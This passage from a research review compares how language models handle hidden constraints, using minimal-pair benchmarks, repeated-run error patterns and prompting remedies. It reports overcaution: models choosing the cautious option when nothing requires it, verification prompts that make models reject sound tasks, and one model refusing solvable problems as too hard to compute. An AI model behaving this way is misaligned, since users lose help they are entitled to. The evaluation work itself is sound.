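| Llama 4 Scout | 41 | 39 | 19 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 erred only by being too cautious. GPT-5.4 was also mostly too cautious but sometimes missed the constraint, while GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout often made both mistakes. In 92 scenarios, GPT-5.4 usually got the active version right, but in 29 of those it gave the same answer after the constraint was removed. Llama 4 Scout did the same in 39 of its 80 such scenarios, so nearly half of its right answers didn't depend on the constraint.

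"Lucky" may be too harsh for some of these answers. A model could correctly work out that a couch needs a vehicle and then recommend one for the lamp as well, because driving is easier. The shortcut fails in an active version, but the cautious option usually still works in a removed version and only takes more effort than necessary. The raters chose the cautious option in about 10% of their ratings of the removed versions. Some of what counts as over-activation is therefore closer to a difference in taste than to a failure of reasoning.

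A model could also get the couch and the lamp right without inferring anything, merely because people often write about couches and vans together. Minimal pairs rule out habits that ignore the edited word, but not associations with that word. Relying on such associations would be harder across 100 scenarios on different subjects, though a model that had picked up enough of them could still do well.

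Presence constraints, where something has to be at the destination, were again the hardest. Averaged over the ten models, p_A was 0.73 for these and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other four types. Over-activation was about as common as for the other types, so the low scores come from models missing the constraint. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got every presence scenario right, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. CORE-100 has only 16 presence scenarios, but the difference from the other types is too large to be due to chance.

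The other two versions help to explain the misses. When a clause stated the constraint, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87% to 98%. A neutral clause in the same place made almost no difference to any model, so the gains came from the clause's content, not the extra words. These two models can evidently act on the constraint when it is stated.

### Why the human score is optimistic

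DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity of 0.876 is slightly above the raters' 0.867. But the raters' choices also determined which scenarios went into CORE-100. Scenarios they disagreed about were rewritten or dropped, which removed the cases that would have lowered their score. Because at least four of five raters chose the intended answer in each version, human selectivity could not have been below 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The same people also took part in all three rounds, so they saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already rated.

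A new group of people would probably score lower, and the best models would then look better by comparison. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) gives some idea of how people do on small edits that nobody has filtered in this way. Studdiford and Lupyan asked 142 people to complete short everyday scenarios. In one, Ali turns on the stove with soup on it, and the soup gets warmer. In another, Ali turns on the stove while the soup is on the table, so the soup gets colder. People did well on the first scenario but often failed the second.

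Across all the scenarios about a change of state, people were right 92% of the time when the action caused the change and 79% when it didn't. Selectivity is the sum of the two accuracies minus 1, so theirs was about 0.71. For scenarios about movement, where people scored 88% and 70%, it was about 0.58. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the mistakes, since people in a second group tended to repeat theirs when they saw the same scenario again. DeepSeek R1 got 90% of all the questions right, compared with 71% for people.

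These aren't the CORE-100 scenarios, and they can be awkward. For example, the reader has to assume that soup on a table was warm to start with, or it wouldn't get colder. But they suggest that 0.867 is a high standard for a model. Studdiford and Lupyan also argue that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. If so, selectivity below 1 doesn't show that a model uses shortcuts that people avoid.

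### Two averages or a count of pairs?

Selectivity compares two averages, which may not show what happens within each pair. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that accuracy on each of two versions does not determine how often a model gets both right. A model that scores 50% on each might get both versions right in half of the pairs and both wrong in the rest, or it might get exactly one right in every pair.

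A model can score much higher on individual items than on matched pairs. *Lost with a Map* (2026) tested models on matched pairs of dialogues in which the currently correct value differed. One small Qwen model was right on 43.4% of the individual items but got both members right in only 2.7% of the pairs. These scores are close to the 50% and 0% that a model would get by choosing the same value every time.

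In CORE-100, the two methods happen to agree. A model's p_A counts the scenarios where it got both versions right plus those where it was cautious both times. Its p_R counts the scenarios where it was cautious both times plus any where it got both versions wrong, choosing the shortcut when the constraint applied and the cautious option when it didn't. Subtracting one from the other gives:

S ≈ (share with both right) − (share with both wrong)

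Only one of the 1,000 combinations of model and scenario had both versions wrong, so selectivity is almost the same as the share of pairs a model got entirely right. The two could differ widely on another test. A model that got half of the pairs entirely right and half entirely wrong would have a selectivity of zero, the same as a model that always said "drive".

### The grader can make the same mistake

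A program, rather than a judge model, graded the answers for CORE-100's main results. To compare the two methods, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 of the answers, 120 from each version. When GPT-5.4 was given only the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, it agreed with the program every time.

They then gave GPT-5.4 the same description of the scenario for all four versions. The description included the hidden constraint, such as that a drive-through requires a vehicle, which was no longer relevant in the removed version. GPT-5.4's marks still matched the program's on all 360 answers to the other three versions, but on only 25 of the 120 answers to removed versions. It marked 95 of the 96 correct answers to removed versions as wrong.

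The mistake is easy to make because reusing one description for both halves of a pair saves work. A researcher who relied on those grades would conclude that the models over-activated in 119 of 120 cases, when the true number was 24. HOB gave its judge a note saying that the constraint no longer applied, so it didn't have this fault.

Judge models need to be tested on both good and faulty replies. *PersEvalBench* (2026) examines whether models can judge how well a chatbot's reply uses the information it has about the user. When told to look for evidence first, the judge models caught more of the faulty replies but also rejected more of the good ones. On a test with only faulty replies, this would have looked like an improvement.

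The judges in that study also did much better when they saw a good and a faulty reply together. They picked the good one 89.0% of the time, but when they scored each reply separately, they gave the good one a higher score in only 63.0% of the pairs, with most of the rest tied. Seeing the contrast was a large hint, and it would be a hint to a model answering questions too, so the two versions of a minimal pair belong in separate conversations.

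A program that extracts answers from replies can also make mistakes. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scoring program treated the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer. Some replies gave the right answer and then explained why the others were wrong, so the program marked them wrong. This produced a false difference of 29.8 percentage points. CORE-100 is less exposed to this problem because at least 99.3% of each model's replies followed the required format.

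### A minimal pair for the three cars

The same method can test whether a model distinguishes acceleration from speed. The following questions are invented for illustration and use the three cars from earlier: car A goes from 0 to 100 km/h in 10 seconds, car B goes from 20 to 50 km/h in 2 seconds, and car C holds a steady 120 km/h.

- Which car picked up speed fastest? (B)
- Which car was going fastest? (C)

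A model that treats "fastest" as a request for the highest speed will answer "C" both times, while one that has learned to treat the question as a trick about acceleration will answer "B" both times. Selectivity compares how often a model answers "B" to the question about picking up speed (p_A) with how often it answers "B" to the other question (p_R). Both models score zero, as does one that guesses among the three cars.

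This pair has a gap, though. A model could notice the words "picked up speed" and then choose the car with the shortest time, which is also B. Changing one number closes it. If car B takes 6 seconds, it gains only 5 km/h per second while car A gains 10, so the car that picked up speed fastest is now A. Car C is still going fastest:

| How the model chooses | Picked up speed fastest, B takes 2 s | Picked up speed fastest, B takes 6 s | Going fastest, either time |
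|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | B | A | C |
| Always by highest speed | C | C | C |
| By total gain in speed, if the question says "picked up speed" | A | A | C |
| By shortest time, if the question says "picked up speed" | B | B | C |

Each of these shortcuts now fails on at least one question, and which one it fails on helps to identify the shortcut. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) uses a similar design on a larger scale, with 4,374 items in which both the situation and the statement to judge come in minimal pairs. A real test of the car question would need many sets of numbers, with the cars in different orders, because a model could too easily answer a single set correctly by chance.

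### Forced choice, English and viral questions

Giving a model two options makes scoring easy, but people don't usually ask for advice that way. A free reply could say that a lamp is easy to carry unless it's a tall one, which is sensible but matches neither option exactly. Listing the options may also make a question easier. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, originally had some questions with free-text answers. Once nine of them had a list of options, the number of cases where a model was wrong even after receiving the relevant rule fell from 107 to 16. Either the models had known the answers but worded them differently, or the lists revealed the answers.

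The format may affect which mistakes a model appears to make. In HOB, where models answered in their own words, GPT-OSS-120B was right on 71% of the questions with a constraint and 87% of those without, so it mostly under-activated. In CORE-100 the pattern was reversed, and it was right on 87% of the active versions and 76% of the removed ones. Li, Krishnan and Padman also found under-activation in this model, using an earlier set of 100 scenarios graded by a judge model. The questions and the grading changed along with the format, so the cause is uncertain. A label such as "too cautious" that fits a model on one test may therefore not fit it on another.

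CORE-100 is also only in English, and minimal pairs don't always stay minimal in translation. In French, replacing the couch with a lamp also changes the article, from *le canapé* to *la lampe*. The distinction between speed and acceleration could be even easier to lose. *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) describes a physics question that a language model translated into Somali. When the question was translated back into English, "speed" had become "velocity" and the "horizontal floor" had become a "smooth horizontal floor". The question depended on friction, so adding "smooth" left it with no correct answer.

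Famous questions cause a further problem, because a memorized "drive" would raise p_A without any inference. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that small edits help here because a model recalling an answer will tend to repeat it after an edit that changes the meaning, whereas a model that is reasoning should adapt. Repeating a recalled answer would also explain some of the mistakes that Yan and colleagues found, such as o1's "12 hours" for the drifting boat.

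A model that has memorized "drive" and also gives that answer to the gift card question does not become more selective, because p_A and p_R rise together. This protection against memorization lasts only until both questions in the pair are online, since a model can then memorize both answers. After that, only newly written pairs will show whether the model still relies on memorization.

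## Do different models fail in different ways, and do the newest still fail?

Two models can have the same score and make very different mistakes. Suppose each answers ten questions ten times and gets 90 of the 100 answers right. One model has a *failure pattern* because it gives the same wrong answer to one question in all ten runs. The other makes *scattered errors*, getting each question wrong once, each time in a different run.

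Asking a question again helps only if the model's errors vary between attempts. If the second model answers each question five times, the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. The first model will still be right 90% of the time, because it gets the same questions wrong every time.

Real models fall somewhere in between. In *EarthRecord* (2026), a November test on satellite images, 12 models answered 226 questions three times each. Three of them had almost the same average:

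| Model | Average | Right all three times | Mixed results | Wrong all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 164 | 36 | 26 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 81% | 154 | 49 | 23 |

About 79% of GPT-6 Astra's wrong answers were on questions it missed every time, compared with 53% of DeepSeek Flash's. These counts don't show whether a model repeated the same wrong answer.

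A model's average score can also stay stable while its results on the same task vary from run to run. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding test from the same month, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most stable overall score but the least consistent results on individual tasks, because its good and bad runs canceled out.

Neither test is about wording, but the car wash question produced both kinds of error. In Wunderlich's repeated runs, most models recommended walking every time, while GPT-5 did so only occasionally. Models can also err in opposite directions. In CORE-100, some models over-activated and others under-activated.

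### A physics test the models had not seen

In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models 21 multiple-choice questions about relative motion. The physics was standard, but the questions had not appeared online, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. Each model answered every question 30 times between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026. The questions came as screenshots, many with hand-drawn diagrams.

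On 11 of the 21 questions, all three models were right in nearly every run. The most revealing results came from a few of the others:

| Question | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone crosses a river as a boat passes | 93% | 40% | 0% |
| Water in a container sliding down a frictionless slope | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| The same container on a rough slope | 57% | 33% | 3% |
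| A pendulum in free fall | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Average of all 21 questions | 97% | 89% | 73% |

Gemini 3 Pro's lowest score was about 13%, on a question where it chose the same wrong option in 87% of its runs.

In the drone question, Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes on a boat. A drone flies from one bank to the other, and the question is whether it moves faster for Alice than for Roberto. The diagram shows the drone flying straight across, at a right angle to the boat's path. If its speed for Roberto is v and the boat's speed is u, its speed for Alice is

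v′ = √(v² + u²)

This is always greater than v. With a drone at 4 meters per second and a boat at 3, Alice sees the drone move at 5 meters per second.

GPT-5.2 answered in all 30 runs that nobody could tell without knowing the speeds. That would be correct if the drone flew diagonally. At an angle θ to the boat's direction, the formula becomes

v′ = √(v² + u² − 2uv cos θ)

With θ at 60 degrees and the drone still moving at 4 meters per second, Alice sees it move at 3.6 meters per second from a boat moving at 3, and at 5.3 from a boat moving at 6, so the answer would depend on the speeds. GPT-5.2 mistook a line that looks slanted because of the drawing's perspective for a path that really was slanted, then applied the right physics to it.

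Most errors on this test come from misread diagrams, not wording. Tufino and colleagues found this by checking each reply's description of the picture separately from its physics. All of Gemini 3 Flash's wrong answers involved a misread picture, as did most of the other two models' errors. The pendulum question was an exception because GPT-5.2 described the picture correctly but got the physics wrong.

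One failure did come from wording. A question about acceleration used the word "comoving" to translate an Italian phrase for a frame of reference attached to a body. A body never moves relative to a frame attached to it, so its acceleration in that frame is zero. GPT-5.2 often took "comoving" to mean a frame that matches the body's velocity only for an instant, and was right in 1 of 30 runs. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", GPT-5.2 was right in 80% of runs. Both Gemini models were right every time with either word.

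The averages don't reliably show which model knows more physics, because the Gemini models reasoned before answering and GPT-5.2 initially did not. When GPT-5.2 also reasoned first, its average rose to 85% or 86%. Its score on the frictionless slope question rose from 7% to as high as 90%, but its score on the drone question stayed near zero. The improvement on the slope question complicates the researchers' explanation, because they had attributed most of the errors on that question to the picture as well. Describing the diagrams in words and asking again would test this explanation more directly.

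### Do models make the same mistakes as students?

The same questions had gone to 267 first-year physics students in Trento, who averaged 62%. They answered in Italian, on paper. When students were wrong, they spread their answers over several options, while each model tended to settle on one:

| Question | Most popular wrong option among students | GPT-5.2's most frequent wrong option |
|---|---|---|
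| Drone | B (9%) | C (100%) |
| Frictionless slope | A (30%) | E (93%) |
| Rough slope | C (24%) | A (70%) |
| Pendulum | A (27%) | B (40%) |

The models' most common mistakes were often not the students' most common ones, which counts against the idea that models simply absorbed common misconceptions from what people write. The results are weaker evidence that models repeat the same mistakes more consistently than people do, because the students' figures combine 267 people who each answered once, while a model's figures come from one system that answered 30 times. A single student who answered 30 times might well repeat one mistake too.

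Some of the models' correct answers were lucky. On the frictionless slope question, Gemini 3 Pro misdescribed the pictures in 25 of 30 replies but still chose the right option every time, because its misreading affected only one of the wrong options.

### BrainBench

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models in March 2026 on 100 brainteasers without diagrams. The questions fall into 20 categories of five, each category built around one kind of trap. One question asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Another asks whether someone whose internet is down should google the problem or call the provider.

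| Model | Accuracy | Questions right in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 80.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 74.0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7% | 24% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning were almost equally accurate, but Haiku's errors were more scattered. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had the same overall score but different weaknesses. For example, GPT-4o scored 80% on questions whose framing sets up a misleading pattern, while GPT-4o mini scored 47%.

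It's unclear how strict the last column is. Tang writes that each model answered every question ten times, but the published totals are out of 300, which means three runs of 100 questions. A model that is right 90% of the time has a 73% chance of being right three times in a row, but only a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row.

The car wash question would belong to the "implicit physical constraint" category, in which something has to be at the destination. The eight models averaged 40% there, tied for the lowest of any category. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini scored zero, while the other six averaged about 53%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the best at 73%. Tang describes 40% as near chance, but the two zero scores suggest a consistent preference for the wrong answer, because a model that guessed between walking and driving would sometimes be right.

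Each model gave only 15 answers per category (five questions, apparently run three times each), so one answer changes its category score by nearly seven points. The overall ranking isn't very firm either. When Tang translated the questions into Chinese, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose by six points, as much as the gap between the best and worst Claude models in English.

Three of the questions never got a correct answer from any model. They may mislead every model, or their answer key may be doubtful, as it is for the modified river-crossing puzzle. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for humans but didn't test any people, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

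### When only the famous question improves

On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that ChatGPT could now solve the car wash problem and count the r's in "strawberry", a task that chatbots were notorious for failing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) reports that when a user asked about "cranberry", which also has three r's, ChatGPT found one. Its reporter found that GPT-5.5 got "strawberry" right but counted two r's in "cranberry". GPT-5.5 also still recommended walking to the car wash, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6.

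TechRadar suggests that OpenAI may have hard-coded the answer for "strawberry", but training on the many web pages that discuss the word could have the same effect. Two or three tries are also too few to show that "cranberry" is reliably harder.

Grok answered the car wash question correctly and added that it had become a popular test of whether a person or an AI understands the actual goal. A model that recognizes the question may still work out the answer, but its success is weak evidence of how it would handle a similar question about a boat that needs to reach a repair dock.

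It is hard to tell from informal retests whether a different answer comes from a better model or a different product. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, tried the question in the ordinary chat apps of 12 model families on 3 May 2026. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking in exactly the same words. Four models that generate text partly at random would be very unlikely to do that independently, so the app may have sent all four requests to the same place or reused a stored reply. GPT-5.2 recommended driving when asked through Microsoft Copilot, but that version also had extra instructions.

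Mistral's app answered correctly in two of three modes in March and in none after a new model replaced the old one. The method described on candc3d's *The Carwash Test* allows one run per setting, and three answers from each model can't establish a decline. chorrocks also acknowledges that Claude's success in its adaptive mode could be due to earlier exposure to the question.

### Scores in the second half of 2026

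Nobody seems to have published results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 on CORE-100, BrainBench or the relativity test. GPT-6.2 Astra did very well on Humanity's First Exam, but few of those questions have a hidden constraint. The closest evidence comes from slightly older models on other tests.

One of these is SimpleBench, a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including trick questions. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives an average human score of 83.7%. The best models have now passed it:

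| Date of score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| Before June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The September scores come from a copy of the leaderboard on the website Tabbit, and the date of the June score comes from a newsletter by Doroshenko.

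The improvement since 2024 is far too large to be chance, but the models' lead over people is less certain. According to Tabbit, the human score comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers, the margin of error is about five points, or more if some of the nine were much better than others. The standard instructions, reproduced in Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, also help the models by telling them to pick "the most realistic answer" and, for most models, to think step by step. Someone asking a chatbot about a car wash doesn't include these instructions. The score is an average over five runs, so we can't tell from it whether a model misses the same questions each time or different ones.

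### Four replies to an impossible problem

In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 14 recent models from 28 September to 1 October 2026. They gave each model 30 mechanics problems that contained something impossible, along with 30 solvable versions. Every reply had to end with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions didn't mention that a problem might be flawed.

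In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads make the left end lift by about 3.5 millimeters, yet the problem states that a gauge there shows it moving down. Four models dealt with this in four ways:

- GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and replied "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 pointed it out too, set the gauge reading aside, solved the corrected problem and marked it "solved".
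- Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculation without questioning it.

The same differences appeared across the 30 problems. To classify the missed flaws, Yang and Wang relied on AI raters:

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, first run | Main pattern when it missed the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | No misses |
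| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | Stated the flaw, then solved a corrected problem |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 | The same |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | The same |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | Often checked, but drew the wrong conclusion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | Mostly didn't check |

Whether Fable 5.1's reply about the beam is a failure depends on how it is used. An engineer would see the warning and might prefer the reply to a refusal, but a program that checks only for the word "solved" would use numbers that belong to a different problem.

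As in CORE-100, interpreting these scores requires the solvable versions. GPT-OSS-120B rejected ten impossible problems, compared with Sonnet 5's three, but it also rejected 14 of the solvable ones. Its stated reason each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

Because Yang and Wang generated new problems for the test, memorized answers can't explain the improvement from Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5. The improvement also appeared in a second round about a day later. Of the ten problems that could be compared, Sonnet 5.5 rejected nine that Sonnet 5 did not, and Sonnet 5 rejected none that Sonnet 5.5 did not, although three of Sonnet 5's attempts ended without a reply. The gap is probably larger than it would be on other types of problem, since the researchers chose these types partly because they were difficult for Sonnet 5.

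In the other comparison between an older and a newer model, the gap mostly disappeared in a second round of tests. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in its first three runs, while the older Opus 4.8 rejected seven. In the second round, with the same instructions, Opus 5 rejected only 12 and Opus 4.8 rejected nine. Opus 5 still solved 28 of the 30 solvable versions, compared with 29 before, so it hadn't become worse at mechanics. Yang and Wang can't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model offered under that name or whether Opus 5 varies more than its first three runs suggest.

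## Do better prompts, clearer wording or more reasoning fix the problem?

Newer models do better on some of these tests, but most people have to work with the model they have. They can state the missing fact, tell the model to think about the goal, or let it reason for longer. A company that builds models can also train them to ask clarifying questions. Each remedy should raise selectivity, meaning that the model respects a hidden constraint when it applies without becoming more cautious when it doesn't.

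### Stating the hidden fact

If models miss a constraint because they fail to infer it, stating it should correct most of their mistakes and make little difference to models that seldom make them. Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern in CORE-100. Compared with a neutral clause, a clause stating the constraint raised accuracy by 11 to 16 percentage points for the three models that had missed it most often, Llama 4 Scout, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B. The other seven models gained at most 7 points, mainly because they had fewer mistakes to correct.

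Claude Sonnet 4.5 fits the pattern less well. It missed the constraint in 6% of its runs on the original questions and in 5% when the clause stated it explicitly, so most of its misses must have another cause.

However, a user who knows which fact to state hardly needs the advice. Supplying background facts without explaining why they matter is easier but works less well. When Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and the user's Honda Civic was in the driveway, the model recommended driving to the car wash in only 6 of 20 runs.

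### Writing down the goal first

That was one of six conditions in Jo's February study, which set out to find the part of a prompt that fixes the car wash question. The parts came from InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews. The most important was STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a template that job candidates use to structure their answers. It told the model to describe the situation, say what needed to be accomplished, choose an action that would achieve it, and give the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each condition, with the car wash 100 meters away:

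| Instructions | Runs that recommended driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| Role and facts about the user | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and facts about the user | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and further background on the errand | 20 of 20 |

Chance can't plausibly explain the rise from 0 to 17, or the difference between STAR and the facts about the user. Jo also credits the facts with adding 10 percentage points to STAR's result and the background with adding another 5, but those gains amount to only two runs and one run.

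Jo thinks STAR works because the "Task" step makes the model write down what the trip is for before it recommends anything. This is plausible, since the expert role included a general instruction to think problems through carefully, and that hadn't helped by itself. But Jo didn't test an instruction to write out the reasoning without a template, so writing almost anything relevant first might have helped. Jo also didn't include an errand for which walking was right, so the test can't rule out that STAR made the model favor driving in general.

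Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested whether STAR still worked inside a real product, InterviewMate. With the ten-line prompt from the first study, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a repeat test. InterviewMate's prompt contained the same template but had grown to more than 60 lines. With that prompt, the model recommended driving in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

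Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics, not generalities", which may encourage the model to give its conclusion before STAR can influence it. In one reply from a separate informal test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." It then worked through the template, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

The main trials support this explanation less clearly. If the model had reasoned correctly after committing to an answer, its replies should have mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash. With the first profile, none of the 20 replies did. With the second, seven did, but only two of those counted as recommending driving, so answering before reasoning may explain the other five.

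The long prompt also differed in telling the model to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for a four-part template, and to play a candidate in a job interview. Jo didn't remove these instructions one at a time or try prompts of intermediate length. The study is a good reason to test a template inside the prompt where it will be used, but it doesn't show that length itself caused the worse results.

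### Warning that a request may be impossible

Wu and colleagues tried simpler instructions on SaliTrap's impossible requests. They put one of three texts in front of each request:

- *Check*: see whether the tools, materials and conditions meet basic real-world requirements, and if not, say so and stop.
- *Two steps*: judge in one sentence whether the task is feasible, then either explain the problem and stop, or continue.
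- *Warning*: the question may contain a hidden premise that can't be true, so judge that before answering.

If these work, models should avoid more traps:

| Added text | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 13.4% |
| Check | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Two steps | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| Warning | 47.8% | 34.7% |

The gains range from about 18 to 31 points. The *check* text also cut the share of replies in which GLM-5.1 did the task without objecting from 27.1% to 0.4%. But GLM-5.1 avoided only 57.4% of the traps, so in most of the remaining cases it must have noticed the problem and continued anyway.

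These scores can't show whether the prompts also make models refuse sound requests, because SaliTrap doesn't contain any.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested a similar instruction on both sound questions and questions with a false assumption. The instruction told two small models to point out any false assumption instead of answering. Llama-3.1-8B objected to 74% of the faulty questions, but also to 57% of the sound ones. In one case it wrongly said that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did even worse, objecting to 76% of the faulty questions and 78% of the sound ones.

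Llama and Qwen objected more selectively when they received the instruction only for questions where a probe of their activations suggested a problem. Llama objected to 42% of the faulty questions and 14% of the sound ones, and Qwen to 41% and 16%. This method reduces needless objections but misses more faulty questions. It also requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

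More capable models can do better, though not all of them do. Zhou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Blind Compliance*, tested 1,600 impossible tasks and 200 sound ones, all based on images that contain text. In some of the impossible tasks, the text was too blurred to read or a necessary figure was missing. In each cell below, the first number is the share of impossible tasks the model rejected, and the second is the share of sound tasks it wrongly rejected:

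| Model | No instruction | Told to verify first | Told to verify if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15.4% / 0% | 84.4% / 9.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 21.1% / 0.5% | 81.3% / 15.5% | 61.3% / 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 23.9% / 4.5% | 87.8% / 60.0% | 77.7% / 15.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.4% / 17.0% | 61.5% / 79.5% | 81.3% / 19.5% |

No single wording is best for every model. The stricter instruction clearly helped GPT-5, but it made Gemini 3.1 Pro reject sound tasks more often than impossible ones. The milder wording fixed most of that. It also prevented many of GPT-4o's needless refusals, but GPT-4o then failed to reject another fifth of the impossible tasks.

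Even GPT-5's result looks less impressive when most requests are sound. Suppose 13 of every 100 requests are impossible. At its reported rates, GPT-5 with the stricter instruction would catch 11 of those 13 but also reject about 8 of the 87 sound requests. Without the instruction, it would catch two and reject no sound requests. The instruction may be worth having when a wrong answer is dangerous, but it could be a nuisance in casual use.

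### Testing prompts on minimal pairs

Li and colleagues tested four short instructions on both versions of every CORE-100 scenario:

- Think step by step.
- List the conditions that must be true for the goal to be accomplished.
- Break the goal into the steps or resources it requires.
- Imagine that the most prominent resource or place were unavailable, and check whether the answer would still achieve the goal.

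A useful instruction would raise selectivity. Most of them barely changed it:

| Model | Step by step | List conditions | Break down goal | Imagine absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 | −0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 | +0.009 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 | +0.026 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 | −0.311 |

The first three columns show the 12 comparisons the researchers preregistered. With that many comparisons, one could easily look significant by chance, so they applied a *Holm correction*. This multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on, stopping at the first result that is no longer below 0.05. DeepSeek R1's gain from breaking down the goal remained significant, at 0.0032 × 12 ≈ 0.038. The next result, GPT-OSS-120B's loss from the same instruction, did not, at 0.0102 × 11 ≈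 0.11. Only one of the 12 comparisons showed a reliable change, an improvement of just 0.041.

The researchers kept the fourth instruction out of this group because it hints at what the test is about. Despite the hint, it reduced DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. When the constraint applied, the model was almost as accurate as before, but when the constraint was absent, it chose the cautious option 31 percentage points more often. It seems to have treated the thing it was told to imagine missing as actually missing.

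Listing conditions had looked much more effective on HOB, the researchers' earlier and less controlled benchmark. There it raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share from 51.2% to 57.8%. Llama's overall improvement was misleading because it came from questions without a constraint, where its score rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On questions where a constraint applied, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

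GPT-5.4's improvement is harder to dismiss. Its score rose from 71.8% to 82.4% on questions with a constraint and from 58.9% to 70.9% on those without. But a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right in all ten attempts, so the instruction may partly have made the model more consistent on questions it already usually got right.

### Why do the studies seem to disagree?

Part of the explanation is how much room each model had to improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at zero on Jo's question. Claude Opus 4.6 already answered every active question in CORE-100 correctly, so a prompt could help it only by reducing over-activation.

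This can't explain GPT-5.4's results. The model missed about half of the questions of the car wash type, and these misses account for nearly all its errors in CORE-100. None of the four instructions raised its accuracy on the active questions by more than half a percentage point, so they did almost nothing to correct the mistake that STAR had seemed to fix in Claude.

The order of the reply could explain this difference. CORE-100 required models to put their choice on the first line. A model that doesn't reason before it replies would have to choose before it could list any conditions, which is the problem Jo suspects in InterviewMate's prompt. HOB let models answer in their own words, so GPT-5.4 could write the list first. DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it replies, had both the one reliable gain and the largest loss, which also fits this explanation.

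Li and colleagues don't attribute the disagreement to a single cause, because HOB and CORE-100 also differ in how they pair and score the questions. Asking for the choice on the last line instead would be a simple test of whether order matters.

The studies also score caution differently. In Jo's experiments and in SaliTrap, the cautious answer is always right, so a prompt that only makes a model more cautious gets full credit. CORE-100 subtracts the effect of this added caution. Jo's results are strong evidence that STAR can change the answer to the car wash question, but not that it makes a model better at recognizing when the car is needed.

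### Letting the model reason for longer

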